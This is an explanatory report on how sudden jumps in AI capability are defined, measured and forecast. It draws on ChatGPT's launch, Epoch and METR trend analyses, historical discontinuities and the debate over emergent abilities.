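# Sudden jumps in AI capability: how they are anticipated, and whether suddenness predicts lasting impact

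## What a capability surprise is, and what lasting impact means

A capability surprise is the arrival of an ability that few people expected, or that few expected so soon. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, used the phrase for weapons and tactics that catch a country unprepared. In artificial intelligence (AI), it applies to systems that write, program or reason better than forecasters expected by that date. A capability here is something a tester can get an AI system to do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses the system for that.

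People usually have to respond to a sudden jump in AI capability before they know its effects. An investor decides within weeks whether to buy in, and a government may start drafting rules within months, while the effects can take years to show. It would help them to know whether suddenness predicts lasting impact. But "sudden" and "lasting" each have several meanings, and one well-known event shows that a jump can be sudden or lasting in one sense and not in another.

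### The release of ChatGPT

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released a free online chatbot called ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions and write prose.

ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, was a modest technical step. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it had built the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training early that year, using the same methods as for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers first write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learns to imitate them. Trainers then rank alternative answers by quality, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and engineers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that second model. VentureBeat reported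 that OpenAI had announced a closely related model, text-davinci-003, two days before the launch.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, compared six OpenAI models on nine language-understanding tasks, using 21 datasets. The version they treated as ChatGPT did about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three, including reading comprehension. When asked to judge reviewers' opinions of particular laptop features, without seeing worked examples, the two scored roughly 86 and 84 percent. These tests do not measure how good a model is to talk to, which is what OpenAI had been working on, so ChatGPT's improvement over text-davinci-003 may well have been larger on some measure of conversation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that other laboratories were not far behind OpenAI and that the novelty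 lay in the public's perception, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary,'*. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, called LeCun's view only half the story, in a week when Microsoft was reportedly about to invest another $10 billion.

The number of people who used ChatGPT surprised even the staff who built it, who already knew what the model could do. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gathered some of their recollections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been very enthusiastic about the chatbot, and the company had shelved it that fall before deciding to release it. John Schulman, who worked on it, expected it to gain a following but not to become anywhere near as popular as it did. Some employees bet on how many users it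 would have in its first week. According to reporting that Willison (2023) quoted, the highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to an estimate by the bank UBS reported in Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS thought no consumer application had ever grown faster. The estimate used an outside firm's web traffic data, which put daily visitors at about 13 million, more than double the December level. The exact total is uncertain, but the growth was clearly very fast.

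### Four senses of "sudden"

A *discontinuity* is progress far above what the earlier trend implied. In AI, the trend usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technologies from ship-building to chess programs, AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate and recorded those above ten. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built. Its construction was gradual, though. Parisians watched it go up for two years, and about forty years passed before anyone built higher. Measured against the tallest structures still standing at the time, the jump was only 54 years, so the size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which trend is used. AI researchers call abilities emergent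 when larger models show them and smaller ones seem to lack them, which makes these abilities natural candidates for discontinuities.

A *surprise* is an outcome to which forecasters had given a low probability. Surprise depends on forecasters' beliefs, so it can occur even when a trend is smooth. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in the rating of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. But when a machine beat the world champion during that period, it still surprised anyone who had thought in 1984 that this would never happen.

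The size of a surprise has a standard formula:

surprise in bits = −log₂(*p*)

The surprise of an outcome is −log₂(*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave that outcome beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance that some AI system will pass a certain examination within the year. If the system passes, the surprise is −log₂(0.05), or about 4.3 bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit, so the pass was slightly more unexpected than four heads in a row. If the system had failed, as the forecaster expected, the surprise would have been about 0.07 bits.

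Getting an honest *p* is harder than doing the arithmetic. Someone has to define the event and write down its probability in advance, because afterwards anyone can describe what happened in enough detail to make it look almost impossible. The launch of ChatGPT doesn't meet this requirement, because the betting pool recorded only guesses about a number, with no probabilities attached. We can tell that the best guess was too low by a factor of at least ten, but we can't calculate the surprise in bits.

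Whether an event is a surprise also depends on the forecaster. The Defense Science Board recalled a New York Times article of October 9, 1903, which suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. On the same day, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that they had begun assembling their own machine. The Board reviewed events that had surprised the United States over the previous half century or so and concluded that someone had foreseen nearly every one, but that the warning had been lost among hundreds of others that looked equally plausible. The Board had the benefit of hindsight, and a few of any hundreds of warnings will come true by luck. Still, its finding is a reason to doubt any claim that nobody foresaw an event, and it is more useful to ask which forecasters failed to foresee it and what probability they gave it.

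An *unveiling* is the moment when the public first sees an ability that already existed. ChatGPT was in large part an unveiling, because its underlying model had finished training months earlier. It also fits one of the origins of surprise that the Board listed alongside laboratory breakthroughs and unusually rapid fielding, which is a new use of something that already exists. An unveiling need not involve any other sudden change. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates in June a translation system its staff have used since January. If the system is about as good as the trend implied and forecasters predicted, and only a few specialists want it, then little changes in June except that the public knows about it. Someone who dates the capability from the announcement will mistake months of progress for a one-day jump.

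*Fast uptake* means that many people begin to use something soon after they can get it. It is the early part of diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to general use. Uptake depends heavily on price and ease of access, so even an ordinary technology can be taken up very fast. If a company adds a familiar translation feature to a messaging app with several hundred million users, tens of millions of them may be using it by the end of the week. If the company announced the plan a year earlier and rivals already offer the same feature, people learn nothing new from the launch about what translation software can do.

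### Three levels of lasting impact

A lasting impact is an effect that persists years after the event. A claim of lasting impact has to state how the effect is measured and over how many years. It helps to distinguish three levels of impact.

A jump has a lasting impact on capability if the trend stays higher than it would otherwise have been. Suppose the best score on a benchmark usually rises by 5 points a year, but one year it rises by 25, putting it four years ahead of the old trend. If progress then resumes at 5 points a year, the lead is permanent. If the score instead stands still for four years while researchers learn to use the new method, the old trend catches up. The jump is the same in both cases, and two years later the score is still above the old trend in both.

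At the level of use, a capability has lasting impact if people keep using it after the novelty wears off. ChatGPT has done well by this measure. OpenAI's published figures, as listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), rise from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024 and 1.2 billion in the fall of 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) pointed out that this count can include one person more than once if they have several accounts or devices. Paid use is harder to dismiss, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports more than 100 million paid users, counting business seats.

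It is less clear what has lasted. The brand and the habit of asking a machine questions in ordinary language have persisted. But the 2026 product includes agents that read a subscriber's email and browse websites without prompting, and OpenAI now heads its old launch post with a note that ChatGPT has changed substantially. Those 1.2 billion people are not using the ability OpenAI introduced in 2022, or at least not only that ability, so their number doesn't show how long interest in the original model would have lasted.

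The widest level is the economy and society. On ChatGPT's third birthday, Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025) claimed that the technology had already transformed the world economy, geopolitics, education and the internet. That may be right, but the article gives no measurements to support it. Testing the claim would require choosing a measure, such as output per worker or exam results, and comparing how it changed with how it would have changed without ChatGPT. If several laboratories had similar tools, as LeCun's remark suggests, a rival might have released a popular chatbot a few months later. In that case, the effect of ChatGPT itself would be much smaller than the effect of chatbots in general.

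So the verdict on a single event can differ from one level to the next. ChatGPT barely moved the scores that Ye and colleagues collected, yet it changed what a great many people do every week. The verdict depends just as much on the period over which impact is judged. By early February 2023, Fortune (2023) had reported that ChatGPT's growth had dispelled the idea that it would fizzle out. Later figures supported that judgment, but two months of growth were not enough to establish it. Short periods also favor sudden arrivals, because a technology that spreads gradually has not had time to do much. Very long periods are difficult for a different reason. By then something newer has usually replaced the technology, and any remaining influence is through its successors.

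### The question as a comparison

With the terms fixed, the central question is which of two probabilities is larger, and by how much:

P(lasting impact | sudden arrival) and P(lasting impact | gradual arrival)

The vertical bar means "given". The natural way to estimate either probability is to use a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. This requires a collection of sudden arrivals and a collection of gradual ones, both including failures.

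A list of famous sudden successes leaves out both the sudden arrivals that had no lasting impact and the gradual arrivals. The table compares two made-up histories, each with 20 sudden arrivals, of which 8 had a lasting impact, and 200 gradual ones. The histories differ only in how many of the gradual arrivals had a lasting impact.

| | Lasted | Faded | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden arrivals, both histories | 8 | 12 | 40% |
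| Gradual arrivals, history A | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Gradual arrivals, history B | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Sudden arrivals are more likely than gradual ones to last in history A, and less likely in history B. Yet the list of famous sudden successes contains the same 8 cases in both histories, because it leaves out everything else. The list can therefore show that sudden arrivals sometimes last, but not whether suddenness predicts lasting impact.

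People tell stories about breakthroughs that changed the world and forget the ones that did not, so the well-known cases are not a representative sample. AI Impacts estimated that the argon flash, an extremely bright artificial light source, was worth about 1,000 years of earlier progress in light intensity, yet few people have heard of it. People also tend to overlook gradual successes. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress in telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, between 1840 and 2015, though hardly anyone would deny that telecommunications had lasting effects. The AI Impacts sample may itself overrepresent jumps, because it was drawn from trends that seemed likely to contain them. Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, a share that AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound for technology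 in general.

If "sudden" means fast uptake and "lasting" means many users a few months later, the two measures capture nearly the same thing and will agree whether or not the impact persists. Lasting impact has to be measured in a later period than the capability's arrival, and preferably with a different metric.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* comes closest in this literature to directly addressing whether sudden jumps predict lasting impact. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The group knew of no general tendency for technologies that are very important once mature to begin with larger jumps, though it had not searched specifically for one. This remark is about how important technologies began, not whether technologies that began suddenly became important. Using it to forecast lasting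 impact requires a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often sudden starts occur among technologies that last than among those that fade.

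## Extending measured trends to see fast change coming

A jump counts as a discontinuity only by comparison with an earlier trend, so a forecaster needs a trend to extend in order to anticipate fast change. Extending one takes five steps: choose a measure of capability, choose a scale to plot it on, fit several candidate curves to past results, test each curve on results left out of the fit, and put an interval around the forecast. The measure and the scale can change the forecast as much as the curve can, though people argue mostly about the curve.

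### Two measures of capability

A single benchmark makes a poor long-run measure. A hopeless model and a merely bad one may both score 0 percent, and two excellent models may both score 100, so the benchmark separates models only while they are somewhere in between. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each model has a single capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

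expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable capability numbers if other models' scores link those tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. On the current scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

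METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Skilled professionals attempt many of them against the clock, and METR's researchers estimate the length of the rest. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

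P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), which can be much shorter than *h* when *p* is high. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's fit gave about 12 hours at 50 percent success but just over one hour at 80 percent.

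METR estimates the interval with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples the tasks and attempts many times, refits the curve each time, and reports the spread of the results.

### The scale can create or hide a jump

Percentage points understate progress near the bottom of a benchmark's scale. If the best score on a hard benchmark rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year, the gain looks trivial beside a rise from 10 to 20 percent, though both double the score. A common remedy is to convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

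| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | −3.89 | −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Measured in log-odds, the rise from 2 to 4 percent is nearly as large as the rise from 10 to 20, and larger than the one from 50 to 60. The choice of scale therefore makes a great difference to a forecast. If the score is now 4 percent and gains 2 percentage points a year, it will reach 14 percent in five years. If it gains 0.71 in log-odds a year, it will reach about 60 percent. Someone watching the percentages would think that progress had suddenly sped up in the later years, even though the log-odds had risen at a constant rate.

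Low scores are also noisy. On a benchmark of 100 questions, going from 2 to 4 percent means two more right answers, which could easily be luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns 25 percent, so the forecaster has to subtract that before taking log-odds.

The ECI's formula uses an S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability on a log-odds scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, objects that this choice of curve is an assumption. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well, and they would space the models differently. He doesn't think this changes the broad picture, but it means the data alone can't establish that ten ECI points represent the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

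Lewis gives a sharper example using time horizons, which forecasters normally plot on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling takes up the same distance. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. A straight line on the logarithmic chart is good evidence of a regular pattern in the results, but not that AI is becoming exponentially more capable in every sense.

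### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A flexible curve can always fit the past, so forecasters should test it on data that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools.

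Epoch compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. A third allowed one bend. The other five steepened continuously, from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

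Epoch tested the curves on past data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, used it to predict later scores, and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation and refitted the curves, repeating this to the end of the data. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. It also dropped observations to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

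Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of lines did best on those three, with reasoning models showing both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that give similar forecasts for the next six months may give very different ones for the next five years. A forecaster in June 2024 also could not have drawn the pair of lines, because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was not released in preview until that September.

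WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, possibly because its rules don't suit what laboratories have been training models to do. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Laboratories use this in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

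An earlier analysis by Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint, the date at which a fitted trend changes slope. The best ECI score began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024.

The two measures bend within six months of each other, but Lewis argues that both may reflect a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. He estimates that these benchmarks distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. METR's collection also combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the trend steepens around the point where models get past the short ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but it is a good reason not to count the two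 breakpoints as independent confirmations.

The more recent figures show no return to the old pace. Epoch puts growth since late 2024 at 14 ECI points a year, while OpenAI finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's progress may have accelerated a second time. METR examined the company's internal models and estimated that their scores on a similar index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

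### Three forecasts from early 2025

Three hypothetical forecasters are extending the trend in ECI scores from early 2025, when the best model is o1, with a score of about 142. Ana thinks the recent spurt won't last, so she extends the old rate of 8 points a year. Ben extends the new rate of 15. Carla can't decide between them and takes the midpoint, 11.5.

| | Points a year | Forecast for November 2025 | Forecast for early 2027 |
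|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 150 | 158 |
| Carla | 11.5 | 153 | 165 |
| Ben | 15 | 156 | 172 |

After two years, Ana's and Ben's forecasts are 14 points apart, which is 21 months of progress at Ana's rate or 11 months at Ben's. Carla has limited her worst error to 7 points, but she will be off by that much if either Ana or Ben is right about the rate. Her interval should cover at least 158 to 172, and the true score may be more likely to fall near one of the ends than in the middle.

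In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval of about 152 to 158. That counts against Ana, but it doesn't decide between Ben and Carla. The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. The best score grew by about 12.7 points a year from the full version of o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro, but by about 16 points a year if we start from the o1 preview three months earlier. This is why a forecaster should fit a line through many models instead of connecting two record-holders.

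It also helps explain why people recognize a breakpoint only after the fact. When the rate rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the new line is less than 2 points above the old one after three months. The interval around a single model's score can be much wider. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it ran from 129 to 139. One high score could be luck, or a one-time jump after which the old rate resumes. It takes several later models to show that the slope has changed. In simulations with a single clean break, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Detecting the real break took longer, and the data in Epoch's breakpoint analysis ran to December 2025, 20 months after the break.

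Outsiders face a further delay because laboratories don't release all their models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying rate. METR's chart also included unreleased models, and with those added, that explanation no longer fit the data.

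### Inputs that move first

Benchmark scores are available only after a model has been trained, so forecasters also track things that change earlier. The most obvious is computing power, since a developer has to build the computer before training a model on it. But hardware alone is an incomplete guide because methods improve too. Epoch estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a laboratory also triples its training computation in a year, the combined effect is like an increase of about eighteenfold with the old methods.

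Tracking computing power would also have given poor warning of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI helping with the research. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano see a larger role for spending and other inputs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because research money pays for staff and experiments as well as bigger training runs.

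Pretraining loss is a step closer to capability. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is lower when the model predicts better. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the same formula as for surprise, but with a natural logarithm instead of base 2.

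In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's figures for model loss on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the right token about a 37 percent chance, on a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent. Pachocki reported that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

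So the loss may indicate that something is coming without indicating what. It can also fail to reflect a major change. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI scores rose from 126 to 152. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's answers but doesn't lower its pretraining loss, so a forecaster who relied on the loss would have expected stagnation while the other measures sped up.

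The loss then fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. The philosopher Toby Ord has said the graph's shape could be a measurement artifact, and other critics worry about a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Comparing losses between companies is even harder unless they use the same test data and the same tokens. Microsoft used the same data and tokens as OpenAI, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, the curve will flatten even if their abilities keep growing.

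### Saturation and wide intervals

METR's time-horizon chart became less precise just as people began to rely on it to show acceleration. METR needs tasks that a model fails to measure the limit of its ability, and the best models now fail very few. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours. This interval was too wide to show whether the apparent speedup of early 2026 was real.

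Small choices about the data can change the estimates substantially at this end of the scale. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, the Opus 4.6 estimate dropped to just over 7 hours. Surprisingly, when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its midpoint toward longer tasks. The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimate for any single model, since the tasks span such a wide range of lengths, but it also depends on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

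METR has published a list of what the time horizon doesn't mean, written by a main author on the original paper. A 4-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 4 hours, or that people can safely hand it any shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98 percent. Horizons also differ between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and need little background knowledge. Nathan Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that, given such differences, the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The chart is still good evidence that models are improving at software, where the rise is far larger than the errors, but he is right that its vertical axis doesn't measure how well AI can do people's jobs.

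### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam, a technology writer, tried to measure how AI performance differs between benchmarks and real work, using data from inside two AI companies. He estimated that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible assignments. Horizons inferred from ECI scores and METR's chart were 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google.

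Some of the gap may come from whose time is being measured. METR measures how long generally skilled people take, while a specialist who already knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on its own researchers' times, that could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam acknowledges the tenfold difference but thinks the remaining gap is too big to ignore.

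Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecaster. A constant gap only delays progress on real work, since a doubling every 131 days would make up a factor of 33 in less than two years. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some numbers for checking this. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these percentages into METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives a 50 percent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 10 minutes. It doubled every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart. In the same calculation, the 80 percent horizon rises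 only from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam. The calculation is rough, and the 80 percent figures depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. But it suggests that both sides could be right, because agents are quickly learning to do long tasks some of the time while only slowly becoming dependable on short ones.

The mix of work may also have changed. OpenAI cautioned that researchers' choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers instead delegated harder work as the agents improved, the figures understate progress. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

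In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania used Naam's chart to argue against forecasting from trends. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), addresses the same weakness, though it came out the same day as Naam's article and wasn't a reply to it. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but models did worse where success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

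## Predicting abilities that appear abruptly

Steady progress can produce a sudden jump when a result counts only above some minimum. Forecasters may see the jump coming if they track the underlying progress, but they will miss it if they extrapolate only from results that met the minimum. Two Atlantic crossings illustrate this.

### Airplanes and missiles over the Atlantic

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Airplanes were improving more quickly, but they couldn't affect the record for the crossing until one could fly roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead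 of the ships. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in 1919, airplanes had been getting faster for sixteen more years, and the crossing record reflected all of that improvement at once. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts their speed at 106 knots, a jump worth 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The first intercontinental missile made an even bigger jump. An airliner of 1945 could cross at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, averaged something like 10,000, which AI Impacts counts as about 500 years of progress. A missile of this kind coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest range is

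range = *v*²/*g*

where *v* is the launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, the missile has to leave at about 9,800 knots, at an angle of 45 degrees, which gives it about 7,000 knots over the ground. Anything much slower lands in the sea. Rockets therefore couldn't enter the transatlantic record at all until they were more than twenty times as fast as that airliner.

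Grace thinks someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the missile jump. The formula gives the speed a rocket needs, the trend in rocket speeds gives a rough date, and the record for airplanes on that date gives the size of the jump. The date is the weakest part of the prediction. Alcock and Brown were competing for a newspaper's cash prize that had been suspended during the First World War, and no trend in airplane speed would have accounted for that.

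People who forecast language models' abilities also look for something that improves steadily before an ability appears. Their job is harder than predicting an Atlantic crossing, where the distance is known, because nobody knows in advance how good a model must be to do a new task.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, in which models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then did much better once they were larger. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions of Google's LaMDA did so until they reached 68 billion.

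Another of their examples shows that a lack of improvement with scale can mislead even a model's developers. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one. Google later got above-chance results by scaling the usual design up to 540 billion parameters.

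In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

P(whole answer right) = *p*^*L*

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

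| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

When an answer counts as correct only if all 30 of its tokens are right, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.90 accuracy per token has halved its errors but still gets almost every answer wrong. Improving from 0.90 to 0.99 raises its share of correct answers from 4 percent to 74 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent, which isn't really true. When errors cluster in the same answers, more of the other answers are correct, but the score still stays low at first and then rises steeply.

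Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's apparent jump in arithmetic ability depended on how it was measured. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they still required the whole answer to be correct but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The four versions they could test included none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steep but gradual rise in that range would have looked like a jump.

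They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, where over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-Bench had 39 preferred metrics and often scored one task in several ways. LaMDA's apparent jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to each option.

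### What the scoring rule doesn't explain

Partial credit shows that a model is getting closer to the right answer, but it doesn't make the model useful sooner. One wrong digit in a four-digit sum can put the answer off by thousands. Jason Wei has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out that the partial-credit explanation doesn't predict which metrics will jump, or when. Smooth underlying progress helps forecasters only if they can measure it beforehand and work out what level makes the model useful.

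Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mix of data and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which were examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the examination questions, the researchers also tracked a continuous measure, the probability the models gave to the correct choice, and found that it stayed flat until about the same loss.

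The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues caution that this doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25 percent, its score improves to 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. A smooth Brier curve, like LaMDA's, is therefore weaker evidence of growing ability than it appears to be.

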